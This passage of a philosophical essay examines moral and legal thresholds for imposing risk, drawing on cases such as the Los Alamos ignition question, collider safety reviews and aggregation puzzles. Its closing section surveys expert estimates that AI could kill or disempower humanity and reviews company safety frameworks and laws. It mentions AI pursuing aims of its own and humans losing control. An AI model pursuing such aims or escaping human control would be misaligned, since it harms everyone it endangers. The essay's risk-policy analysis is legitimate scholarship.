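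The first option leads to circular preferences, so whichever policy a government chooses, it should prefer another. Suppose it ignores any difference in risk below 10 in a billion. Policy A has a 100 in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe, B has 106 in a billion and C has 112 in a billion. B makes people richer than A does, and C makes them richer still. The government should prefer B to A, because the extra risk is too small to count and people are richer. It should prefer C to B for the same reason. But C is riskier than A by 12 in a billion, which does count, so it should prefer A to C.

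A cut-off avoids the circle but causes a different problem. Suppose the cut-off is 1 in a billion, and each of ten farm chemicals that don't interact has a 1 in 5 billion chance of causing a catastrophe. All ten together have about a 1 in 500 million chance, which is twice the cut-off, so the regulator should approve each chemical but not the set. Stefánsson points out that the regulator therefore can't safely assess one chemical at a time as farmers apply for approval. The example of the 10,000 towns showed much the same difficulty for the de minimis principle.

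Lowering the limit as the number of deaths grows doesn't solve this. If each chemical threatens the same catastrophe, approving all ten raises the probability but leaves N unchanged. The limit would have to depend on how many other risks people are taking. In a note, Stefánsson accepts that a cut-off could avoid the problem if it varied enough, but doubts that such a rule would be coherent, useful and free of ad hoc adjustments. A fixed budget for total catastrophic risk, which each approval would partly use up, seems more workable, but someone would have to decide how to share it between the first chemicals and those not yet invented.

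Stefánsson reports another response from Daniel Steel, a leading defender of the precautionary principle, who takes the results to show which rules of standard decision theory a precautionary planner must give up. The ban on circular preferences is hard to give up, because a planner with such preferences can never settle on a policy. It is easier to accept that ten approvals can be wrong together when each would be fine alone, a view for which Tenenbaum's lift operator example has already provided some support.

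### Three in a million

People have occasionally had to decide how much risk to the whole world was acceptable. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion could start an unstoppable chain reaction in the atmosphere or the oceans. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller analysed the problem in a report that Häggström dates to 1946. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect reactions between nitrogen nuclei to spread through the air, and that a reaction consuming the whole atmosphere was less likely still. But as Häggström notes, they ended by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". He adds that we now know the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people in charge did not know this at the time.

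The best-known figure for the risk comes from an interview with Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. According to Buck, Compton had decided not to go ahead if the chance of a global catastrophe was more than three in a million, and calculations showed that it was slightly less.

Kent doubts that anyone ever made such a calculation. The physicists' report gives no probability and no way to derive one. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, a central figure in the original work, about the number through an intermediary. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large". Yet Compton apparently never corrected Buck's account, so Kent infers that Compton probably did say it.

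If so, the figure is the risk Compton found acceptable, not an estimate of how likely the atmosphere was to ignite. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to 6,900 expected deaths. With one in a million as the limit for a single death and a = 1, the limit for the test would have been about 4 in 10¹⁶, roughly seven billion times lower than Compton's. His figure is close to the limits regulators set for risk to one person. A defender of Compton could reply that the war was killing far more than 6,900 people a week and that the bomb might shorten it. That would be an argument for raising the limit as the expected benefit grows, but most of those at risk had no say in the decision, and many lived in countries that were not at war.

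### Collider safety reviews

Particle colliders raised the same question in peacetime. In 1999 some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert the nuclei it touched into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had theoretical reasons to think it could not exist. They also noted that the Moon has survived similar collisions, caused by cosmic rays, for 4.5 billion years, which puts an upper bound on how dangerous such collisions can be.

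The physicists Dar and colleagues calculated that the chance of rapid destruction over ten years of operation was below 2 in 100 million, and called this a "safe and stringent upper bound". Kent multiplies it by six billion people and gets up to 120 expected deaths. Busza and colleagues gave several bounds, the most cautious of which was 1 in 100,000, or up to 60,000 expected deaths. In their first draft, they had put the corresponding bound at about 1 in 10,000 and written that it left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the phrase after Kent criticised it, and did not try to say in the revised paper what risk would be acceptable.

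Kent stresses that these are upper bounds, so the real risk may well be zero. But a bound is reassuring by itself only if people should be willing to go ahead with a risk that high. Kent argues that the US government would never have authorised RHIC if the collider were certain to kill 120 people, and that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a review panel at the European laboratory CERN, thought it "absurd" to multiply the risk by the world's population. In the formula, Kent uses an exponent of at least 1, while de Rujula's remark fits an exponent of 0.

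Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a different standard, the "asteroid test". Asteroids large enough to wipe out humanity hit the Earth about once every 100 million to a billion years, so under this test a new extinction risk is acceptable if it is below about 1 in a billion a year. Kent replies that a natural danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not justify the deaths by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes. Kent's reply is a good one and applies equally to the US nuclear regulator's goal of keeping reactor risk to a thousandth of ordinary accident risk.

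CERN's own Large Hadron Collider (LHC) led to a more thorough review. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) estimated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have struck the Earth since it formed. The LHC's two largest detectors were each expected to record about 10¹⁷ collisions, so cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth. But anything a cosmic ray creates tends to fly off at high speed, whereas a tiny black hole made in the LHC might move slowly enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues therefore also relied on white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop fast black holes and have survived for very long periods. They concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat".

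The physics paper behind the review, by Giddings and Mangano, was more guarded. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) points out that they had conceded they could not guarantee that the Earth would trap black holes from cosmic rays in every scenario. Nobody published a probability of disaster. But according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke in a talk at Oxford of a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰, which is lower than even the limit that would stop people crossing the street.

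### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculated probability that low is only as reliable as the calculation. Ord and colleagues point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument's being sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report gives the risk of catastrophe as 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of 1 in a million. The total risk is then about a thousand times the reported figure.

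Serious mistakes are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. The RHIC analysis by Dar and colleagues needed about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3 percent chance of at least one error. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the analysis. It relied on the Earth's survival, which is weak evidence of safety because nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. They corrected for this and still found a risk below 1 in a trillion a year.

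Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung* reports that when Ord presented this reasoning to Mangano, Mangano objected that one could assume a 1-in-1,000 chance of error about anything. Ord answered that the analysis was only for experiments that could threaten humanity's existence. This answer is not quite enough, since deciding which experiments could do so already requires some view of the danger.

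Mangano's objection applies more strongly to the other number in the sum, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. A flaw in a proof that black holes evaporate doesn't make it likely that one will swallow the Earth, because several other things would also have to go wrong. Ord and colleagues admit that this number is the hardest to estimate. Their LHC example assumes a 1 in 10,000 chance that the argument is flawed and tolerates 1,000 expected deaths, so the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They think it would be overly bold to assume this without a further argument, though a physicist might reasonably find it easy to accept.

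The figure that a falling limit would require is much harder to defend. With a = 1, the limit for killing eight billion people is 1.25 in 10¹⁶. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of disaster if it is wrong would have to be no more than about 1 in a trillion, and nobody can estimate that chance with any confidence.

Several independent arguments together can justify a lower estimate of the risk than one argument can. If four independent arguments each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance that all four failed would be 1 in 10¹⁶. Giddings and Mangano used three main arguments, so there were other reasons to think black holes harmless even if they did not evaporate. But arguments about the same physics are rarely independent. Kent notes that the bounds drawn from the Moon and stars also rely on theory, so a mistake in the theory could undermine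 both those bounds and the theoretical case for safety.

No safety case could therefore meet so low a limit, and a regulator who insisted on it would have to forbid any experiment for which someone could describe a plausible route to extinction. Arvidsson (2023), in *Safeguarding the Far Future*, proposes that the law test the reliability of the safety assessment instead of its probability figure. A court or agency would ask whether the assessment rests on faulty theory or incomplete knowledge, and whether the scientists who wrote it had an interest in the result. Outsiders have some hope of answering these questions. They would have been useful at Brookhaven, where the first draft described a 1 in 10,000 bound on the risk of destroying the Earth as comfortable. But the answers can only show how far to trust an estimate, and someone must still decide how high a trustworthy estimate can be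 before the experiment is forbidden.

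## Whether any threshold avoids arbitrariness

Critics can call any risk threshold arbitrary on four separate grounds. They may object to the exact number, or to the sudden change from permissible to wrongful at that number. They may object that people can get under the threshold by dividing a risk into parts. Or they may doubt that anyone can measure the risk of a particular act well enough to apply a threshold.

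### One in a million or two

No argument shows that US agencies should set their limit on added cancer risk at one in a million rather than one in two million. Many good distinctions also lack a provably correct cutoff. A man with no hair is bald and a man with 100,000 hairs is not, but baldness doesn't begin at any particular number of hairs. A country that lets people vote at 18 can't show that they become competent on that birthday, but it has good reasons for a line near that age: six-year-olds should not vote and thirty-year-olds should, testing everyone would be slow and open to abuse, and a cutoff near 18 wrongly includes or excludes few people.

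A moral limit on risk could be vague in the way that baldness is, with clear cases on each side and no need for an exact boundary between them. The law could then pick a number from the unclear range, just as legislatures set an exact voting age. It is much harder to believe that morality contains an exact number that nobody chose.

This defence works best when the unclear range is narrow, as with voting ages, where sensible choices run from perhaps 16 to 21. For risk, the examples of the drive and the roulette leave open everything from 1 in 15 million to 1 in 6, and many real cases depend on which number in that range is chosen. So calling a limit of one in a million arbitrary is a weak objection if the alternative is one in two million, but a fair one if the alternative is one in ten thousand.

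Choosing the threshold after seeing the options doesn't avoid arbitrariness. A clinician who lowers her threshold whenever a safer vaccine arrives can always reach the verdict she wants. But as Barrington notes, we then can't infer anything from her judgement about one choice about where the threshold lies in the next.

### A small change in the odds

Suppose the limit is one in a million. One driver exposes a pedestrian to a 0.99 in a million chance of death, and another to a 1.01 in a million chance. The difference is 1 in 50 million, which seems far too small to separate a permissible act from a wrongful one.

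McCarthy asks "why we would even want a line at all". He thinks weighing already explains which risks people may impose, so a line would only complicate the theory. He suspects our reluctance to accept trivial infringements of rights is left over from the belief that rights are absolute. Smith's objection about toast is a possible answer, since it doesn't depend on absolutism.

How much the jump matters depends on what the threshold is for. Under the de minimis principle, the jump is small. If a death counts as a $10 million cost, a driver just below the threshold may count the risk as zero, while one just above it must count it as about $10. With a ceiling, the jump is unlimited, because a large enough benefit can justify an act just below the threshold, but no benefit, even saving a city, can justify one just above it. If crossing the threshold gives someone a right, the jump depends on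 what comes with that right, such as permission to use force.

A sliding threshold such as Kagan's can remove most of the jump, although any theory that sorts acts into permissible and wrong has to change its verdict somewhere. If the good must be ten times the burden, a Sunday drive worth 5 units becomes wrong once the chance of killing Jones passes 1 in 200,000. At 1 in 199,000, a drive worth 5.03 units would still be permissible, so a driver whose trip is worth 5 units falls only slightly short of a justification.

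Even a ceiling can do without a jump. Suppose that no amount of good can justify a risk of t or more, and that for a smaller risk, p, the good must be at least this many times the burden:

1 ÷ (1 − p/t)

When the risk is half the ceiling t, the good must be twice the burden. At 90 percent of the ceiling it must be ten times the burden, and at 99 percent a hundred times. The requirement grows without limit as the risk approaches t, so the absolute ban extends a trend that starts well below the ceiling. Britain's Health and Safety Executive comes close to this approach by demanding a higher ratio of cost to benefit as the risk rises, though a maximum ratio of 10 would still leave a jump to a ban at its upper limit.

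Another option is a grey zone in which acts are neither clearly permissible nor clearly wrong. If the zone has sharp edges, it replaces one jump with two. Tenenbaum's vague boundary between trivial risks and endangering avoids this, but a person whose act falls in the zone still has to decide what to do. She could treat the line's location as uncertain. If she thinks it lies between 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000, she can become more reluctant to act as the risk rises through that range.

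### Two acts at 0.8 percent

Making the ceiling gradual doesn't prevent people from dividing a risk among several acts. Suppose nothing can justify more than a 1 percent chance of killing an innocent person. An agent can perform two acts, each of which has an independent 0.8 percent chance of killing an innocent person and does enough good to justify its own risk. The chance that at least one act does so is 1 − 0.992², or about 1.6 percent. The agent may therefore perform either act but not both.

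Some pairs of acts are permissible separately but wrong together for a good reason. In an example of Huemer's, Susan can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but cutting both will set it off, because one cut changes what the other will do. Huemer's principle, "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", therefore covers only acts that are each permissible whether or not the agent performs the other. The two 0.8 percent acts seem to meet this condition, since neither affects the other's risk or benefit, yet the threshold forbids the pair.

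Thresholds for doing good have the same problem in reverse. Suppose a donor thinks that a high enough chance of producing an artistic masterpiece outweighs any amount of poverty relief. Two struggling artists each need $10,000, and each has slightly less than the required chance of producing one. The donor should give the money to the poor if she considers each gift separately, but should fund both artists if she considers the gifts together, because their combined chance of producing a masterpiece exceeds the threshold.

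One reply is to apply the threshold to whole plans, so that an agent who has performed one of the 0.8 percent acts may not perform the other. This is sensible for two acts, but Huemer shows that it fails for long series. Courts might convict only when the chance of innocence is below 1 in 100,000, a thousandth of the threshold. If every conviction carried that much risk, the chance of having punished at least one innocent person would pass 1 percent after about 1,000 convictions and be a near certainty after a million. A rule about plans would therefore forbid almost any criminal justice system in a large country.

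It is also unclear whose acts belong to the plan. If every jury's verdicts count, each conviction anywhere raises the standard of proof for the next defendant. If only a jury's own verdicts count, one jury might need to be 95 percent sure of guilt while another needs to be 99 percent sure, because the second jury has already convicted someone who had a 4 percent chance of being innocent. Even members of the same jury might have to meet different standards, depending on which trials they have already sat on.

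Absolutists who refuse to add up acts have the opposite problem. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, observes that people may make a trip to buy popcorn and chocolate even though it carries a small risk of killing someone. If enough people do so for long enough, somebody is sure to die for these trivial benefits. Lazar asks whether absolutists who permit each trip have in effect given up their view.

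### Adding up risks to one person only

A different reply is to add up risks only when they fall on the same person. *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch 2008) applies this reply to a case from Frank Jackson and Michael Smith. A skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. He may or may not be doing it on purpose. Suppose we may shoot him if the chance that he is innocent is below some limit. If there are two such skiers on different slopes, we might be permitted to shoot each of them, even though the chance that at least one is innocent exceeds that limit. Aboodi and colleagues accept this because they hold that moral constraints protect individual people and not collections of them, so neither skier can complain about the risk to the other.

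This view works for the courts, since each defendant faces only a small chance of wrongful punishment, but it doesn't help when the same person bears all the risks. If the threshold is 1 in 500,000, three Sunday drives past Jones's house, each carrying a one-in-a-million risk, together exceed it. Jones would then have a right against the series of drives but not against any one of them. Huemer grants that such cases are rarer, but regular drivers often pass the same houses.

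His main objection uses the example of Joe, a soldier fighting a just war. Joe can end the war in three ways, each of which would save many times more lives than it took. Suppose nobody may expose an innocent person to more than a 10 percent chance of being killed.

| Joe's tactic | Chance that a given target is innocent and killed | Expected innocent deaths | Could enough good justify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
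| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 0.1 | No |
| Bomb a building whose 500 occupants are either all civilians or all soldiers | 10% | 50 | Yes |
| Destroy one of ten cities at random, each with a million civilians | 10% | 1,000,000 | Yes |

If Joe has to choose between shooting the brother and destroying a city, then on this view he should destroy the city. This is the polluted river problem again, but with a million certain deaths. The view's defenders could add a limit on the total number of deaths, but then they would be adding up risks to different people after all.

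Huemer proposes giving every reason a finite weight and multiplying it by its probability, much as McCarthy does with harms. Two 0.8 percent risks then weigh at most 1.6 percent as much as a certain killing. The benefits of the two acts also add up, so if each act is justified, the pair is too. This means giving up absolutism, but Huemer thinks little is lost, because rights could still be so weighty that only extreme circumstances would justify infringing them.

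### Boris, Doris and Morris

A risk can also be divided within a single act. In Barrington's example, two military commanders each want to test a missile, and each has an absolute duty not to kill civilians but may ignore any outcome with a probability below 0.3 percent. Boris's missile has a 0.4 percent chance of going astray and hitting a building with 100 civilians inside. He can't ignore that, so he must not fire. Doris's missile is just as likely to go astray, but it would hit one of two buildings, with 99 people in one and 101 in the other. Each outcome has a probability of 0.2 percent, so Doris may ignore both and fire.

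The difference between the buildings could not justify treating the two commanders differently. The danger can also be arbitrarily great. A missile with a 99 percent chance of hitting one of 400 buildings, all equally likely and each with a different number of people inside, would also pass, because each building has less than a 0.25 percent chance of being hit.

A defender might halve the threshold for Doris because her risk comes in two parts. Barrington answers with a third commander, Morris, whose missile has slightly less than a 0.3 percent chance of going astray. Morris may fire. Suppose that if the test succeeds, he will also win one of 400 prizes, each with a probability of about 0.25 percent. Every possible outcome is now below the threshold, so he has nothing left to consider. For the prizes to count, he has to lower the threshold below 0.25 percent, but then the risk of killing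 civilians counts too. Adding the prizes therefore makes it impermissible for him to fire.

The better remedy is to apply the limit to the chance that an act kills anyone. Boris and Doris each have a 0.4 percent chance of killing someone, so neither may fire. Barrington's own procedure, Filtered Maximization, limits the total expected breach of duty. It also treats them alike, because the expected number of deaths is 0.4 in each case. But the filter applies to one act at a time, so two acts can each pass and still exceed the limit together.

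The filter also lets people get around its limit by randomizing. A man is aiming a gun at Amber, and 99 of its 100 chambers are loaded. If the chamber lined up with the barrel is the empty one, many other people will die unless he pulls the trigger. On Barrington's figures, he may not take more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one person, so he may not pull it. But suppose he tosses 14 coins and plans to pull the trigger only if they all land heads. Before the toss, his chance of killing Amber is about 1 in 16,500, so the filter permits the plan. If enough other people are in danger, he even ought to adopt it. Barrington finds this hard to justify. What happens if all 14 coins land heads is odder still. The man then faces a 99 percent chance of killing Amber, so the filter forbids him to go on, but a machine he had set up beforehand to carry out the plan would fire.

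A limit on total risk also counts dangers that the agent can't avoid. Suppose the limit is a 5 percent chance of killing someone. An option with a 4 percent chance is within the limit. But if the agent also has a separate 2 percent chance of killing someone whatever he does, the same option exceeds it, even though the extra danger is no reason to prefer another option. Barrington thinks absolutists should expect this result, since they care about the size of the whole risk. Someone worried about arbitrariness has more reason to be troubled by it.

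### The risk of this particular drive

All these limits assume that an act has a definite risk. The figure of 1 in 15 million for a ten-mile drive is an average over all drivers. The figure for the woman's trip changes if we count only trips by sober drivers, trips on wet evenings, or trips along her own street. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) discusses an argument from Stephen Perry. Suppose a toxin in a factory's air gives 25 percent of the men exposed to it a severe lung disease. If the disease strikes only men with certain traits, each worker either has those traits or lacks them. The 25 percent is then the rate for the group, and no individual worker has a one-in-four risk. Steigleder answers that because nobody knows who has the traits, we should treat every worker as endangered.

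Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, points out that even if everyone agrees on the right reference class, there may be no reliable numbers for it. Her main example is walking a pit bull called Faustus. The owner finds national figures that suggest one accident in about 730,000 hours of dog walking. But Faustus lives in a crowded city and belongs to a breed that people consider dangerous. He is also good-natured and usually on a leash, and his owner is experienced. All these factors seem relevant, but hardly any of them come with reliable numbers.

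The owner could search for more studies, but that is a lot to require before a dog walk. She could guess, multiplying by ten for the breed and by two for the city, then dividing by five for experience and by two each for temperament and the leash. These adjustments happen to cancel out. If the true factor for the breed were a thousand, which Burri says she can't rule out, the risk would be a hundred times higher than this estimate. Or she could keep the national average, knowing that it leaves out most of what matters about Faustus.

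Burri concludes that a limit on individual risk can't guide people. She also argues that an ideally careful statistician would often refuse to give a probability, because the evidence doesn't support one. If the probability is indeterminate, it is also indeterminate whether the act exceeds the limit. Burri finds it implausible that the permissibility of walking a dog or driving a car would so often be indeterminate.

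The same reasoning applies to the woman driving to the supermarket, who has no figures for the effect of her eyesight or her knowledge of the road, though she may not need them. Burri allows that an average can sometimes serve as an upper bound. For example, Lisa, an experienced handler in the countryside, always keeps her friendly Labrador on a leash, so she can be confident that she imposes less than the average risk. Burri denies that the average can be used this way when some factors raise the risk and others lower it. That seems too strict when the risk is far from the limit. If the limit were 1 in 10,000, the driver could underestimate her risk by a factor of a thousand and still be below it, and a one-in-six chance of death would be clearly above it even without statistics.

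Burri's argument therefore counts mainly against applying a threshold to risks close to it. The argument counts at least as strongly against theories without a threshold, because McCarthy's driver has to compare the size of the risk with the good of the trip, whereas a driver with a fixed limit only has to know whether the risk exceeds it.

### Reasons for putting the line somewhere

A defender of thresholds can try to justify the line by appealing to the risks people already bear, a fair public choice, or the needs of institutions that have to apply a rule. The table shows how far each justification answers the four complaints.

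| Ground | Exact place | Jump | Division | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background risk | Partly | No | No | No |
| Fair public choice | Yes | Partly | If people choose a limit on the total | No |
| Needs of institutions | Yes | Yes, for the rule | Partly | Yes, if the rule covers visible conduct |

Comparing an added risk with background risk helps to narrow the range of possible thresholds, because an activity that would triple people's chance of accidental death is clearly different from one that would hardly change it. But the comparison doesn't justify setting the limit at a thousandth of the background risk, as the US nuclear safety goal does, rather than a hundredth. Nothing special happens to a person when an added risk passes that limit, and the limit still applies to only one activity at a time.

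The comparison would be more convincing if the background consisted of risks people imposed on one another equally. Steigleder doubts that such reciprocity can justify even driving. Pedestrians and cyclists who never drive don't expose drivers to the same danger. If we count all the different risks people impose on each other, it is hard to tell whether they balance. So background risk is useful for judging whether a risk is large, but a poor basis for permitting someone to impose it.

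A fair public choice does much better against the complaint that a threshold's exact position is arbitrary. If several numbers are equally reasonable, a community can pick one by a procedure that gives a say to the people who bear the risk. Citizens can also accept that a rule will treat two nearly identical cases differently, as they do with the voting age. They could limit the total risk from an activity over a year, so that nobody can get around the limit by splitting the activity up. But a driver can't learn from a vote how dangerous her own trip is. Majority approval also isn't enough to make the choice fair, since most voters may want cheap flights while only a few live under the flight path.

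Steigleder offers a fairness test that doesn't start from a number. We compare how a general ban on a kind of risk would affect the people who want to act with how a general permission would affect the people in danger. Agents may generally impose a risk if the harm is mild or fully repairable and normally doesn't occur. They may also impose a risk of death if they can control it well enough to be sufficiently certain that nobody will die. Driving passes as long as the driver is careful. Most other risks need a special justification, such as the informed consent of the people exposed.

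The test explains why a careful driver may go out and a reckless one may not, although neither knows her exact risk. Steigleder is inclined to think that someone with a heavy cold need not stay away from everybody, but notes that the test's answers to such questions may vary with a society's shared assumptions. However, careful drivers sometimes kill people, so "sufficiently certain" can't mean completely certain. The theory therefore still contains a threshold, and its location is unspecified.

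Institutions have the strongest reason to want a threshold. An inspector with thousands of sites to visit can't weigh every risk afresh, and firms need to know in advance what she will require. These reasons support a sharp cutoff in the rule even if the morality of the acts changes only gradually. A driver going one mile an hour over the speed limit breaks the law, but she may do nothing noticeably worse than a driver going one mile an hour under it. An agency can also see more of the total risk than a single driver can, which helps when a large risk is divided into many small ones, as long as the activities fall within the agency's remit.

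Adler doubts that a probability cut-off is clear enough to bind officials, which is a good reason to state the rule in other terms. Burri suggests that a society use data about everyone to work out which precautions keep the overall danger low without restricting people more than necessary, and then ask individuals to follow them. A dog owner has to use a leash and a driver has to keep to a speed limit, but neither has to calculate a probability. The threshold applies to the overall danger in the society, which someone can measure.

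Burri allows exceptions that fit a rule's purpose. Stefanie, a retired police dog handler who adopts an elderly Labrador, may skip a compulsory training course that is far away, because she already knows what it teaches. Bill, a beginner, should not adopt an aggressive pit bull that could easily overpower him, even if he always uses a leash. These verdicts are sensible, but each exception reduces the certainty that was the point of having a rule.

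This approach justifies a threshold for public rules, not a probability at which acts become wrong in themselves. It also depends on someone having collected the data and written defensible rules. Burri accepts that it doesn't cover activities without such rules, such as going about daily life in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, when people could not yet quantify the danger they posed to each other.

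## Where frontier AI development would fall

Burri's approach depends on someone having measured the overall danger of an activity. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, has no track record from which to measure that danger. The disaster people fear most, in which AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity, could happen only once, so its probability is a matter of judgement.

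### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

In May and June 2026, a forecasting panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The panel considered two scenarios. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. If it is rapid, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median AI expert gave these answers:

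| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In an older survey, from 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked far more researchers about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. The median does not depend much on the wording. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, three of the four versions of the question had medians of 5 percent, and the other had a median of 10 percent. The 5 percent is not simply a risk of death, because people can be disempowered without dying.

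Some people who build these systems have given higher figures. The table includes several that Axios collected in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) and *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The exact wording of the two 2023 estimates comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

| Person | Outcome | Estimate |
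|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic (2026) | Human extinction within ten years | Over 10% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive (2023) | Something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | 10–25% |
| Amodei (2025) | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner (2023) | AI "turns out catastrophic" | 20% |
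| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | Human extinction | 10–20% |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | Existential catastrophe | 99.99% |

These people are estimating different outcomes. Hubinger's figure is for everyone's death within a decade, while Amodei's could include disasters that most people survive. Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, gives no figure. NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone* reports that he speaks only of a "non-zero" chance, which could mean a negligible risk or a large one.

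Others think the danger is small or that nobody can estimate it. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, calls any number a wild guess but considers AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Hinton also describes such estimates, presumably including his own, as gut feelings. Shendruk (2026) argues in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that a figure like 10 percent sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* add that speculation about extinction distracts people from the discrimination and loss of privacy that AI already causes.

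The critics are right that nobody measured these probabilities, but an unmeasurable risk may still be large. Even if LeCun's comparison is correct, the risk need not be tiny. If a nuclear holocaust had a 1 percent chance of happening this century, something ten times less likely would still have a 1 in 1,000 chance.

It is also hard to correct for people's motives. Some people dismissed Hubinger's statement as marketing because it came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. But in a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that executives soften their language in the press and express more fear in private.

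### What companies and laws limit

Regulators of aircraft and other dangerous technologies limit how often a disaster may happen. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is a level of performance that triggers a precaution such as tighter security or a delayed release. One of OpenAI's thresholds is reached when AI lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

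Capability thresholds resemble Burri's rule that a dog owner must use a leash, in that a company can test for a capability without estimating the probability of disaster. But AI companies have not shown that their precautions keep the overall danger low, as Burri's approach requires.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. No company stated the risk it would tolerate in terms of both probability and severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not make clear how likely such harm could be before the company would stop. Google DeepMind set no acceptance criteria for the risk that its AI would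 pursue aims of its own, and called its thresholds for that risk exploratory.

Some companies judge a new model by how much risk it adds compared with an older model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise without anyone noticing. If each new model is allowed to be 20 percent riskier than the last, the risk after ten models can reach about six times what it was at the start, even though every model passed. The US nuclear safety goal has a similar weakness, because it compares each plant's risk with the background risk.

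The laws also specify severity more than probability. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), California's SB 53 requires developers to assess risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and to publish their precautions. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to disclose their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The 50-death and $1 billion thresholds do not specify an acceptable probability for such an event. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. A strict industry-wide limit on the probability of such events would therefore be hard to meet.

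California can fine a company up to $1 million if the company breaks its own safety framework, according to Stelling and colleagues. The fine gives the framework some force, but it also gives companies a reason to write vague ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring companies to add a safety margin to their thresholds. The margin should allow for tests that miss a capability, models that improve after testing and safeguards that fail. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often leave out this margin.

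The methods needed to replace capability thresholds with probabilities are still at an early stage. Jackson and colleagues describe one approach, which breaks a scenario into steps. Suppose criminals attempt 100 attacks a year, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and each successful attack kills 1,000 people. The expected toll is 10 deaths a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and triples the success rate, the expected toll rises to 60, and a regulator can compare the extra 50 deaths with a limit. This could work for crimes that have happened before, but it is much harder to apply to a loss of human control over AI, which has no precedent.

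### The taxi and the Faust parameter

Häggström illustrates the question of tolerable risk with a taxi ride. You are traveling with two members of your family when a bridge ahead begins to open for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström compares this with the decision Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, faced in August 2025 about whether to release a new model, GPT-5.

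Häggström lists three differences between Altman's case and the driver's, and thinks all three are reasons for Altman to show more restraint. The first is that nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe. The second is that a catastrophe could kill everyone on Earth, which he thinks matters more than the fact that a new model could do far more good than saving five minutes. The third is that the driver asked his passengers first, while Altman has not asked the people he would put at risk.

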